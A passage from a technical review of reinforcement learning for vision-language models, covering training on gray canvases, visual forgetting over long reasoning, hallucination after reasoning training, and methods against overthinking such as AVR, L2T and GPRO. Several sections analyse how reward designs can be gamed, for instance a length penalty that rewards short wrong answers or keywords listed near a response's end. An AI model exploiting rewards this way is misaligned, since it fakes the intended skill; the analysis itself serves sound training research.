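| Look up an entry in a table | 86.7 | +1.9 | +2.3 |

After training with real images, reading a value at a marked position accounted for 72% of the total improvement over the 1,200 pairs. Training on gray canvases raised the score on this task almost as much. Scores for finding a named point, a simple form of localization, hardly changed, although training with real images raised the 7B model's score by 3.5 points. That model's change after training on gray canvases was indistinguishable from zero.

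Longer training made localization worse. Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model on real images for 400 steps in two separate runs, this time with a trainable vision encoder. Its Geometry3K score rose from 17.5 to 43.6 and 45.3, but its accuracy at finding named points rose slightly at first, then fell to 40.7 and 41.3, below the untrained model's 45.5.

The cause is uncertain because these runs differed from the 100-step ones in length, encoder, question selection and reward. In earlier experiments with V-Triune, updating the encoder also damaged detection.

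Blind training produced a related loss. The three models trained on gray canvases each failed 45 to 51 of the 600 localization pairs that the untrained model had passed, and they failed largely the same pairs. All three were wrong on 40 individual pictures from these pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 39 of them. At least one model trained on real images made the same mistake on 29 of those 39, so these errors don't depend on whether the training images are present. A plausible cause is that the training strengthens certain habits of answering, which override what the model reads in the picture.

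### Problems that require looking

Ye and colleagues argue that an outcome reward can teach perception if the model can earn it only by perceiving the image correctly. They call a problem "visually resolvable" if the correct answer depends on the image and the model already succeeds some of the time. The second condition is needed because a group of sampled answers that are all wrong gives GRPO no learning signal.

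The training problems show labelled points in a coordinate system. A typical question is "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" The question does not name the point, so the model has to compare the points' positions before it can read the x-coordinate. In one picture, the lowest point is K8 at (−1, −1). In the paired picture, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer changes from −1 to 6. Other pairs differ in which point is lowest, or in ways that do not affect the answer. In a second type of question, the model only has to give the label of the point described.

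A program generated 2,880 such training questions with 8 or 12 points per picture. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was correct in only 133 of 46,080 attempts (0.3%) without the image. The researchers then trained it with plain GRPO and the usual reward for answer and format, keeping the vision encoder frozen.

Accuracy at finding the target and reading its coordinate rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 training steps and 87.5% after 100. The test used new pictures with 20 points, more than any in training. Accuracy dropped to zero when the researchers replaced the test images with gray canvases. The model also improved on question types absent from training, rising from 62.0% to 95.0% on named points and from 61.0% to 89.0% on marked points. Because the encoder was frozen, the language model must have learned to use the same visual tokens better.

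This time, blind training failed. After 30 steps, models trained with real images scored an average of 35.4 points higher than those trained on gray canvases, across four pairs of runs. The blind models almost never produced a correct answer, so they received hardly any reward except for format.

In a further control, the researchers kept the real images in training but added captions from which the model could often work out the answer. The model still earned nearly the full reward, but its accuracy when tested without captions improved by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points when it was trained without them. Both runs used the same images, reward and number of steps, and differed only in the captions, which reduced the need to look at the images.

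These results come from synthetic plots. The improvement carried over to the separate set of paired plots with named points, where the 7B model's score rose from 76.8 to 94.8. On the tasks with marked plots and tables, scores changed by at most 5.3 points. In the single 30-step runs below, training on constructed problems alone also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Share of constructed problems | Gain in target-finding, 20 points | Accuracy on held-out ViRL39K questions |
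|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 50.9 |
| None | −1.0 | 54.8 |
| One third | +27.5 | 51.9 |
| All | +33.0 | 41.9 |

When one third of the training problems were constructed, the model kept more than 80% of the gain in target-finding. It stayed slightly above the untrained model on ordinary questions but missed most of the improvement that ordinary training would have brought.

### Changing the objective instead

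Other researchers keep the existing questions and add a term to the training objective that favours use of the image. Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), for example, compares the model's predictions for the full image with those for a copy in which some patches are hidden, and rewards a large difference. A model that ignores the image makes the same predictions for both, so it gets no reward from this term.

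*Thinking with Deltas* uses a similar comparison and adds a third copy with visual noise. Noise leaves the content recognizable, so the predictions should stay the same. The quantity to maximize is

GRPO objective + 0.01 · KL(full, hidden) − 0.01 · KL(full, noisy) − 0.05 · (entropy for hidden + entropy for noisy)

KL is the divergence that GRPO uses to limit drift. Here it compares the model's predictions for two versions of the image. Entropy measures how spread out the predictions are. Without the last term, the model could satisfy the comparisons by making vague predictions about the altered images. Gao and colleagues hide patches with a probability of 60% for mathematics but only 20% for medical images, because a hidden patch may contain the whole lesion.

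On six visual reasoning tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.0 with GRPO, 63.7 with PAPO and 65.2 with Gao and colleagues' full objective. Hiding patches alone gave 64.0, and noise alone gave 63.0. Gao and colleagues tested GRPO and DAPO without images but not their own method, so the higher scores do not show that their method makes the model rely more on the image.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, reward the written description of the image separately from the answer. Their measure is the mutual information between description and image. For each token, it is the model's uncertainty without the image minus its uncertainty with it:

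mutual information = H(token | question, text so far) − H(token | image, question, text so far)

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. The method samples ten descriptions, keeps the six with the highest average value and continues each in two ways. All ten descriptions receive the mutual information as a reward, while the twelve complete responses receive the usual reward for a correct answer. A good description keeps its reward even if it leads to a wrong answer.

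*MIRL* reports an average of 70.2 on six tests, compared with 69.2 for DAPO with twelve responses and 69.8 with sixteen. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to choosing promising descriptions and say the mutual-information reward mainly stabilizes training. Their DAPO models scored 75 to 79 on MathVista, while the one in *Thinking with Deltas*, trained on the same collection, scored 61.9. The report that DAPO does better without images may therefore come from an unusually weak run.

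All three methods reward a model for depending on the image, whether or not it reads the image correctly. Suppose a model has to state the height of a bar as a single digit. Without the image, it assigns all ten digits equal probability, an entropy of 3.3 bits. With the image, it gives "5" a probability of 90% and divides the rest equally, which lowers the entropy to 0.8 bits. The mutual information is 2.5 bits whether the bar reaches 5 or 4. Only the reward for the final answer can distinguish these cases, and it does so unreliably.

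Constructed problems avoid this weakness because a misread picture normally leads to a wrong answer and no reward. The evidence for them is also better, since Ye and colleagues compared training with and without images and measured the intended skill directly. The gains of one to three points from the new objectives are averages over general tests, so the two approaches can't be ranked by size of effect. The new objectives have the practical advantage of working with any existing image. Constructed problems require a program that has access to every relevant fact in the picture, which is easy to arrange for a plot and much harder for a photograph.

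## Losing track of the image in long reasoning

A model may read an image correctly in its first few sentences and then contradict that reading later in the same response. This can be a sign of visual forgetting, in which the image has less influence on what the model writes as its reasoning grows longer. Visual forgetting differs from not using the image at all, as when a model works out its answer from the wording of the question, and from misreading the image at the start, as when a model counts three people where there are four.

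The image's influence can also shrink without causing errors. Once a model has written that a triangle has a right angle between sides of 6 and 8, it can calculate the third side, 10, without the figure. Forgetting the image causes errors only when the model still needs a detail that it omitted or wrote down wrongly, and does not go back to the image for it. Experiments therefore have to distinguish forgetting from cases where the model has already written down what it needs.

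### Removing the image partway through

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, ran an early test on QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. The model first solved MathVista problems normally. The researchers then divided each response into eight equal parts, kept the text up to one of the cuts, removed the image and let the model finish. They also cleared the model's stored computations, so the only information left about the image was in the text. They excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the question's text alone.

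The model scored 43.1 with the image present throughout and 40.9 when Sun and colleagues removed it at the midpoint of the reasoning. Removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20%. They conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half of its reasoning.

The test found that nearly all the information the model goes on to use is already in the first half of its response. A model that wrote down the details it needed from the image early on would produce the same result. The test can't show whether the model would have solved more problems by looking at the image again.

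Showing the model the image a second time tests this more directly, since another look adds nothing if the notes are complete and correct. Sun and colleagues did this in their remedy, Take-along Visual Conditioning (TVC), which uses supervised training rather than RL. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B to imitate about 200,000 of QVQ's solutions and measured its average score on MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse.

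| Version of Qwen2-VL-7B | Average of three tests |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.9 |
| Ordinary imitation | 38.3 |
| Ordinary imitation, image shown again at test | 41.0 |
| Image repeated in the training examples only | 41.4 |
| Image repeated in both | 43.2 |

The gain from 38.3 to 41.0 is the clearest evidence, because training was the same and only the second look differed. Some of the notes were evidently incomplete or wrong. However, the program also inserted a sentence prompting the model to look at the image again, which may have helped by making the model recheck its work.

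### Hallucination after training for reasoning

If long reasoning weakens the influence of the image, models that reason at length might hallucinate more. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. On five perception and hallucination tests, every reasoning model scored below its base model, at both 3B and 7B. On four of these tests, models with a cold start before RL scored lower than models trained with RL alone.

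The researchers also built RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions from existing tests. The table lists the 7B models and their scores on RH-AUC, a measure of the balance between reasoning and perception, explained in the next part.

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Length of perception responses | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Cold start, then RL | 55.7 | 44.2 | 163 | 0.46 |
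| OpenVLThinker | Cold start, then RL | 59.2 | 48.9 | 188 | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RL | 63.3 | 50.4 | 110 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka | RL | 62.0 | 54.0 | 140 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | RL | 60.3 | 54.0 | 140 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL | 62.3 | 51.8 | 90 | 0.63 |

The two models with a cold start wrote the longest responses to perception questions and had the lowest accuracy on both halves. But each model had different training data, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain any models under controlled conditions. Comparing models also can't isolate forgetting, since a reasoning model may misread images from the start. One of the two hallucinations that Liu and colleagues present in detail is a miscount of four people as three.

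In other results, reasoning RL did not always increase hallucination. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for several models on HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 questions about images that are easy to misread. A higher score means fewer hallucinated answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.0, and plain GRPO raised this to 53.2. MM-Eureka scored 54.8 and VL-Rethinker 55.4, while Vision-R1, which had a cold start, scored 49.5. GRPO also raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 59.2 to 60.4, although a test of this size has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

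The choice of test probably explains part of the conflict. Many HallusionBench questions require some inference about what the image shows, so better reasoning can raise the score even if perception does not improve. Still, the rise under plain GRPO was measured in a controlled comparison with the base model, which the survey of public models lacks.

### Changing the length of the reasoning

To study length within a single model, Liu and colleagues used three methods. One sets a fixed limit on the number of reasoning tokens. Another stops the model partway and adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. The third, latent state steering, changes the model's internal features. The researchers average these features over long responses and over short ones, subtract the second average from the first to get a direction d, and add a multiple of it at every layer:

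steered features = original features + α · d

A positive α lengthens the reasoning and a negative one shortens it, within limits of ±0.15.

Accuracy usually rose as reasoning got longer, then fell. Longer reasoning helped on MathVista, while scores on MMHal, a hallucination test, peaked at short or moderate lengths. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered scores on both kinds of task, so for these models some reasoning was better than none, even on perception questions.

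Steering may change more than length. Models tend to write long responses to hard questions, so the direction d may also reflect difficulty or uncertainty. A large change to internal features can also disrupt a model by itself. The decline at long lengths is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it first appears.

RH-AUC summarizes how reasoning and perception change together. For each length, the researchers measure reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H, then rescale both to run from 0 to 1. They sort the pairs by R and calculate the area under the resulting curve:

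RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) · (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

A model might score 40, 45 and 50 in reasoning and 60, 58 and 50 in perception at three reasoning lengths. Rescaled to the model's own range, these scores become 0, 0.5 and 1 for reasoning and 1, 0.8 and 0 for perception, which gives an area of 0.65. If perception had already dropped to 52 at the middle length, the area would be only 0.35. A high value means the model's reasoning can improve for a while before its perception suffers.

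The rescaling makes RH-AUC a poor measure of a model's accuracy. ThinkLite-VL-7B beats the 3B version of Ocean-R1 by 10.5 points in perception and 4.8 in reasoning, but has a slightly lower RH-AUC (0.52 versus 0.53).

### Forcing an early answer

Tian and colleagues varied reasoning length without altering the model's features. They let R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 reason normally, cut each response at a comma, full stop or line break, and prompted the model to answer immediately. Repeating this at several points in a response shows how accuracy changes as the reasoning proceeds.

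On MathVerse, LogicVista, MMStar and HallusionBench, the first part of the reasoning raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy then levelled off or fell. The drop was clearest on MMStar and HallusionBench, the two tests that depend most on visual detail, where accuracy fell more than two points from its peak and lost almost all the benefit of reasoning. Responses averaged only 265 tokens for R1-OneVision and 291 for Vision-R1.

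To find out whether the late errors were visual, the researchers had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong responses by their main error. It classified 55.23% as perception errors and 33.05% as logical errors. They then counted an error as recoverable if the model would have answered correctly had its reasoning been cut off at some earlier point. They report in one passage that 32.35% of perception errors were recoverable, but elsewhere they say most were, which would fit if 32.35% were a share of all errors.

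| Position of the cut | Errors that a single early answer would have avoided |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| Any of the four | 15.4% |

These figures count only the correct answers that further reasoning made wrong. Further reasoning also corrects some wrong answers, so the net fall from the peak is about two points. Later cuts recover more errors than earlier ones, so the model often reached the correct answer past the midpoint and lost it near the end. A steady loss of visual information would have made early answers the most reliable.

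Tian and colleagues also tried to reverse the decline by inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back" at four points in the reasoning, or by showing the image again at lower resolution at those points. Over ten tests, VLAA-Thinker's average rose from 51.7 to 52.3 with the sentence and to 53.2 with the image. The larger gain from the image suggests that the model needed more than a reminder to check its work. Showing an unrelated image as a control would have made this more certain.

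### Attention as evidence

Studies of visual forgetting often use attention to show how much a model relies on the image. Sun and colleagues found that QVQ's attention to the image had largely faded after the first 20% of the response. Tian and colleagues plotted a similar decline for Vision-R1 on a MathVerse problem.

Some of this decline is automatic and would occur even if the model's preference for the image didn't change. Attention weights sum to 1 and the number of visual tokens is fixed, so the image's share tends to shrink as the model generates more text. With 144 visual tokens and 56 tokens of question text, a model that weighted all tokens equally would give the image 72% of its attention at the start. That share would fall to 29% after 300 tokens of reasoning and about 2% after 6,000.

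This also helps to reconcile the decline with Li and colleagues' layer analysis, which found that RL models attend to the image more than their cold-start versions do. The analysis compares the two models' average attention, while forgetting is a decline within a single response. If the share of attention on the image falls from 30% to 4% in a cold-start model and from 34% to 8% in the RL-trained model, RL has increased attention to the image even though it still declines in both.

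Liu and colleagues report that a reasoning model attends to the image less than its base model. This could also be true if the cold start lowers attention and RL restores part of it, but nobody has used the same measure at all three stages. Differences in response length would affect such a comparison.

Even a real decline in attention may be a poor indicator of errors. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, compared correct and incorrect responses from Qwen3-VL-2B on 500 problems. Attention to the image followed a similar course in both. They also measured how much masking the image changed the model's next-token predictions. This effect stayed larger late in correct responses but fell almost to zero in incorrect ones.

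Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Remember-R1* that attention to the image declined less in correct responses. Difficulty could produce that difference, because hard problems lead to both more errors and longer responses, and longer responses dilute attention more. Difficulty could also contribute to the masking result, but masking has the advantage of measuring an effect on the model's predictions.

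Training experiments support this caution. When Tian and colleagues rewarded a model for attending to the image, its average score on six tests was 51.8, only slightly above the 51.6 it reached with GRPO. Rewarding it for correctly judging statements about the image raised the average to 56.0.

### Checking perception during training

That second reward is part of Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), the training method in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. GPT-5 first writes 20 short claims about each training image, half true and half false, without seeing the question. During RL, VAPO cuts each response at 20 random points, adds one claim at each cut and asks the model whether it is true. These checks do not become part of the response.

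A correct judgment gives a score s of 1 and a wrong one 0. The perception reward is a weighted average in which later checks count more:

R_perception = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, with wₖ = exp(1.5 · position of the check / length of the response)

A check at the end therefore has about 4.5 times the weight of one at the beginning. The program adds 0.1 times this perception reward to the usual answer and format rewards, but only if the answer is correct. Without that condition, a model could earn the perception reward by hardly reasoning.

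The checks also provide some of the best evidence that the model forgets the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged the claims less and less accurately as its reasoning went on, until it was close to guessing. GPT-5 had written the claims without seeing the question, so notes the model made while solving the problem would rarely help it judge them. The model had not yet gone through RL for visual reasoning, so that training cannot be the original cause. The drop in accuracy may instead show that the model handles interruptions badly in the middle of a long argument. After VAPO, it judged about 90% of the claims correctly throughout its reasoning.

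| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 40.7 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| LogicVista | 42.6 | 45.5 | 50.9 |
| MMStar | 54.9 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| HallusionBench | 50.0 | 53.2 | 57.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 46.3 | 51.5 | 55.9 |

The content of the claims mattered in smaller runs on 5,000 problems. Across six tests, GRPO averaged 49.0 and VAPO 52.5, but VAPO averaged 49.8 when the model could judge the claims from general knowledge or logic. In a separate comparison with five claims per image, using the claims as checks gave 51.0, compared with 49.3 when they were used as extra training questions.

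It is less clear that VAPO works by preventing late forgetting. With all the checks in the first 60% of the response, the average was 51.8, so early checks alone produced 80% of the gain. Increasing the number of checks from 1 to 20 improved accuracy by 4.8 points on problems with responses under 300 tokens and by 4.5 points on problems with longer responses, whereas a remedy for forgetting should help long responses more. VAPO may mainly teach the model to read images better at every stage.

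### Rewarding the use of the image along the way

Remember-R1 applies its rewards to the original response instead of interrupting it. For about 38,700 training problems, another vision-language model listed keywords for the visible content and drew boxes around the regions needed for the answer, and human annotators corrected both. Chen and colleagues then added three rewards to the one for a correct answer:

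- The vocabulary reward increases with the number of listed keywords in the response, and a keyword counts more if its last mention comes late.
- The memory reward is 1 plus the average attention to the image at the end of the response, minus the average at the start.
- The region reward is the share of visual attention that falls inside the boxes, with more weight on later tokens.

Unlike VAPO, Remember-R1 gives these rewards even when the answer is wrong. A response could also earn much of the vocabulary reward by listing keywords near its end.

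For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, removing one reward at a time shows what each contributes. The averages below cover all seven tests in the study.

| Training | Average of seven tests | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 51.9 |
| GRPO with the answer reward only | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| Remember-R1 without the vocabulary reward | 55.9 | 62.0 |
| Remember-R1 without the memory reward | 56.5 | 62.2 |
| Remember-R1 without the region reward | 55.5 | 61.7 |
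| Remember-R1 | 57.6 | 65.5 |

Remember-R1 gains 2.8 points over ordinary GRPO. The memory reward, which targets forgetting most directly, makes the smallest difference on average, at 1.1 points. Attention to the image still declines after this training, but more slowly. Because attention is part of the reward, the slower decline shows that training achieved its target but is not independent evidence that the model forgets less.

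### Reflection anchors

Gong and colleagues instead reward the image's influence on the model's predictions, and only at selected points. Their method, reflection-anchor policy optimization (RAPO), is based on a mathematical bound which implies that changing a token's prediction can help later reasoning only if several continuations are plausible at that point and the continuation depends on the image.

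RAPO measures the first factor by entropy, which is high when the model is undecided. It selects the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy as anchors and applies the GRPO update only there. Words such as "examine", "reconsider" and "instead" are common among them, which explains the name. To measure the second factor, the program compares the normal predictions with those the model makes when it has no access to the image or to earlier anchors. It blocks the earlier anchors because they may already carry information from the image. Each anchor adds this term to the objective:

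0.01 · max(eᴴ − 2, 0) · √KL

H is the entropy at the anchor, and KL is the average divergence between the two predictions over one to three tokens. The quantity eᴴ is roughly the number of likely continuations. The term is zero when there are two equally likely continuations, and its weight is 2 when there are four.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | PAPO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.16 | 40.79 | 40.44 | 43.01 |
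| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.56 | 53.38 | 53.50 | 55.11 |

These are averages over six tests. In the 2B model, restricting the GRPO update to anchors without the added term gave 41.46, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the influence of the image. Hiding only the image, not the earlier anchors, lowered the average to 40.43, slightly below GRPO. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 made training collapse, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the model becoming more sensitive to the image at the expense of correct answers.

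The researchers also trained the "Thinking" version of the 2B model, which writes about 6,000 tokens per response, compared with about 2,000 for the standard version. RAPO's lead over GRPO was 2.4 points, barely more than the 2.2 points in the standard model. On the four reasoning tests, the lead grew from 2.7 to 3.6 points, as expected if RAPO reduces forgetting. On the two general tests, the lead shrank from 1.3 points to almost nothing.

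## Reasoning too long about simple images

Many visual questions need little or no written reasoning, but a model trained to reason often writes hundreds of tokens about them. Reasoning that uses extra tokens without raising accuracy is called overthinking. Often the model has already found the right answer, and the extra reasoning only wastes computation. In other cases, the model then replaces the right answer with a wrong one.

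An outcome reward does not discourage either case. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) notes that the training signals for today's text reasoning models depend on correctness, not length.

### Wasted reasoning and lost answers

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured the two cases separately. Like Tian and colleagues, they cut responses short to force an early answer, but they did so at every line break and recorded the first cut that produced the right answer. They call the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the full response also ends in the right answer, and harmful overthinking if it ends in a wrong one. The table shows their results on MathVista. DualMind-VLM is a model trained to choose whether to reason.

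| Model | Immediate answer | Full reasoning | Stopped at first right answer | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | 67.9 | 72.8 | 82.4 | 9.6% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 65.5 | 70.4 | 81.4 | 11.0% |
| VL-Rethinker | 70.5 | 73.0 | 84.9 | 11.9% |
| DualMind-VLM | 69.5 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 6.6% |

Full reasoning still scores 2.5 to 5.2 points higher than answering immediately, so it corrects more answers than it spoils. On AI2D, a test of school science diagrams, the gain is only 0.4 to 1.2 points. The scores for stopping at the first right answer are an upper bound, because stopping there requires having the correct answer in advance. A model that switches between two options will also be right by luck at some stopping point.

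In one harmful case, a model counted six bricks correctly, then wrote that two were missing on the right and answered five. Loss of visual evidence over a long response could explain some of these errors, but not all. When another model sorted 4,842 harmful cases by their main error, logical errors were about as common as visual ones, and calculation errors were rare.

Stopping early can reduce accuracy. Caldarella and colleagues ended each response once its answer had stayed the same for five steps, which halved the length but lowered average accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that harmful overthinking, in which a response reaches the right answer but ends with a wrong one, rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. That increase is doubtful, because accuracy plus the harmful rate gives the share of questions for which the response had the right answer at some point. Shortening the same responses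 cannot raise this share, yet in the reported figures it rises from 76.6% to 82.7%.

### How many questions need no reasoning

Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, estimated how often Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking reasons unnecessarily. Of 1,000 randomly sampled questions, the model could answer 36.7% without the reasoning stage and 32.1% directly.

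For the first percentage, the model described the parts of the image relevant to the question, without solving it. The researchers then had it answer from this description alone, without the image. For the second, they prompted the model to answer at once, without a description or any reasoning. The same question can pass both checks, so the two percentages should not be added. Lucky guesses also count as passes, and a description written for a particular question may already contain the answer.

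The researchers also asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the model's correct responses as briefly as possible. In 35.4% of cases, the original response was more than three times as long as the rewrite. This overstates the avoidable length, because GPT-4o-mini could use the finished solution to identify unhelpful steps, which the original model could identify only by trying them.

On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-4B scored 81.3 with 477 tokens per response, while the Instruct version scored 84.8 with 45. The Thinking version did better on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, where it scored 45.8 to the Instruct version's 37.9.

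### Choosing a response format

Huang and colleagues trained models to adapt the format of their responses to the question. Their framework, AVR (adaptive visual reasoning), has three formats: a direct answer, a description followed by an answer, and a full response with description, reasoning and answer. Supervised training on 11,000 examples teaches the model to write all three. Reinforcement learning on 44,000 questions then teaches it when to use each, with a reward that depends on correctness, format and length.

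The length term must be designed carefully, as a simple example shows. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the program subtracts 0.5 for every 1,000 tokens. AVR instead multiplies the reward by 300/n when a response has n tokens, if n is more than 300. The last column shows the same basic reward of 1 or 0 multiplied by this factor.

| Response | Tokens | Reward with subtraction | Reward with multiplication |
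|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, direct | 20 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Right, short reasoning | 400 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Right, long reasoning | 2,400 | −0.20 | 0.13 |

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward makes a short wrong guess earn more than a long correct solution if the penalty per token times the difference in length exceeds 1. With a small enough penalty, the correct solution earns more. *Learning When to Think* (Lin, Zou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a normalized length with a weight of at most 0.10. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.10 shortened responses to school science questions from 28.9 to 15.7 words, while accuracy stayed between 96.4% and 96.9%.

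In GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect when all responses to a question are wrong. Such a group would normally produce no update. With the penalty, if one of five wrong responses is short and the other four are equally long, the short one gets an advantage of +2.0, the same as a lone correct answer would get. The model then learns to give short wrong responses to questions it can't yet solve. Multiplying the correctness reward by a length factor avoids this, since wrong responses still get zero.

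AVR's complete reward is less safe than the length factor alone:

reward = length factor × (format reward + diversity bonus)

The format reward is 1 + f for a right answer and −f for a wrong one, where f is 0.5 for a direct answer, 0.3 for a description with an answer, and 0 for the full format. The model therefore gains from a short format only if its answer is likely to be right. The diversity bonus favours formats that are rare within the group, whether or not the answer is right. It equals d × (1 − the format's share of the group), where d falls from 1 to 0 during training.

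At the start of training, in a group with one direct answer and seven full responses, a wrong direct answer receives a reward of −0.5 + 0.875 = 0.375. A correct full response of 1,500 tokens receives only 0.2 × (1 + 0.125) = 0.225. In such a group, the wrong direct answer would keep receiving the higher reward for about the first 28% of training. By the end, it receives −0.5 and the correct full response receives 0.2.

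The bonus is there for a reason. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the 2B model soon gave only direct answers.

### Shortening only the right answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) restrict the length preference further in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*. Their method, L2T, compares each response i with every other response j in its group. The comparison depends on the group's pass rate:

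- In an easy group, it is the difference in reward, Rᵢ − Rⱼ, minus β · ΔL if both responses succeeded.
- In a medium group, it is the difference in reward alone.
- In a hard group, it is the difference in reward plus β′ · ΔL if response i succeeded, response j failed and i is longer.

Here ΔL is the difference in length, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and β and β′ are fixed weights. A response's advantage is the average of its comparisons, normalized within the group. A wrong answer gains nothing from being short, and on hard questions a long correct solution earns extra credit. Correct answers still score higher than wrong ones after averaging if β is smaller than the gap between their rewards. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) takes a related approach for text models and controls length only where the sampled answers show a clear gap in accuracy.

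L2T can also replace some of its written reasoning with codes for cropped or enlarged views of the image. The model writes these codes itself instead of running an image-editing tool. A small part of the reward encourages codes on perception questions and text on reasoning questions.

### A gate that can return to the image

Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization (GPRO, not to be confused with GRPO) chooses among three processing paths at every token instead of making one choice per response. Diao, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization*. They replaced every second feed-forward layer, a standard component of a language model, with a module containing the three paths. The fast path is the original layer. The slow perception path uses attention to retrieve details from the visual features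 again, and the slow reasoning path processes the recent text again.

A small network, the gate, selects the path from the model's current state, its uncertainty about the next token and a summary of the image. It learns from a reward with three parts:

reward = correctness + 0.1 × cost + 0.2 × calibration

The cost term is negative and grows in magnitude with each use of a slow path. The calibration term penalizes uncertainty when the final answer is correct and confidence when it is wrong. As written, the calibration term adds a penalty for every token, so it probably favours short responses as well.

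On MathVision, the gate routed 73% of tokens to the fast path, 17% to slow perception and 10% to slow reasoning. Removing slow perception lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on MathVision and 4.4 on MathVerse, while removing slow reasoning lowered it by 1.7 points on each.

### Accuracy and savings

The table compares AVR-4B with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, and GPRO-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built on.

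| Method | Test | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVR | MathVista | 45.8 → 43.1 | 1,724 → 489 |
| AVR | MathVision | 40.3 → 39.2 | 1,824 → 511 |
| AVR | MMMU | 58.3 → 59.8 | 1,332 → 129 |
| AVR | OCRBench | 81.3 → 85.6 | 477 → 59 |
| GPRO | MathVista | 68.2 → 74.2 | 189 → 115 |
| GPRO | MathVision | 25.6 → 31.2 | 443 → 196 |
| GPRO | MathVerse | 46.9 → 48.7 | 389 → 188 |

Across seven tests, AVR-4B used 69% to 90% fewer tokens than the Thinking model. It lost accuracy on both mathematics tests and gained on the other five. The gains may not come from brevity alone, because AVR starts from the Instruct version and receives its own training. The MathVista scores in this study are oddly low, since the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B reaches about 68 elsewhere.

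AVR learned to distinguish the tasks, using the full format for 78.3% of MathVista questions and 23.1% of OCRBench questions. On OCRBench, its full responses were right 75.2% of the time, while responses with only a description and an answer were right 90.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that unnecessary reasoning caused this gap, but it would also appear if the model reserved full responses for difficult questions.

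GPRO-7B gained an average of 3.7 points across five tests and shortened its responses by 46%. However, FAST-7B, a model trained with length-sensitive rewards and no gate, averaged 56.9 to GPRO's 56.8 in the same comparison, with responses of almost the same length. GPRO's slow paths also use computation without writing tokens, so its token count understates its total computation.

Chen and colleagues trained GRPO and GSPO baselines from the same supervised model as L2T, which makes the comparison fairer. L2T-7B averaged 63.9 on eight tests, compared with 62.9 for GRPO and 62.5 for GSPO, and wrote fewer tokens than both. It averaged 207 tokens per response on perception tests and 416 on reasoning tests. Removing the length preference raised these averages to 235 and 470. Removing the reward for choosing between codes and text raised them to 293 and 547, so that reward saved more tokens than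 the explicit preference for short answers. Neither change affected accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

### When the reasoning collapses

Training a model to reason briefly can make its reasoning too short. When Chen and colleagues extended L2T's last training stage and removed the filter that limited the number of easy questions, the model's reasoning shrank to a nearly fixed template of about 10 tokens, even on problems that need several steps. They call this "CoT collapse", after chain of thought.

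| Tests | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | L2T | L2T after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, average of four | 63.6 | 71.2 | 68.6 |
| Reasoning, average of four | 52.3 | 56.5 | 44.3 |

The collapsed model kept most of its gain in perception but fell eight points below the original model in reasoning. This is probably because responses that are all correct differ only in length, so even a small preference for brevity produces a full-sized update. With enough easy questions, these updates dominate, and the model starts answering hard questions briefly too. Chen and colleagues changed the training time and the filter together, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

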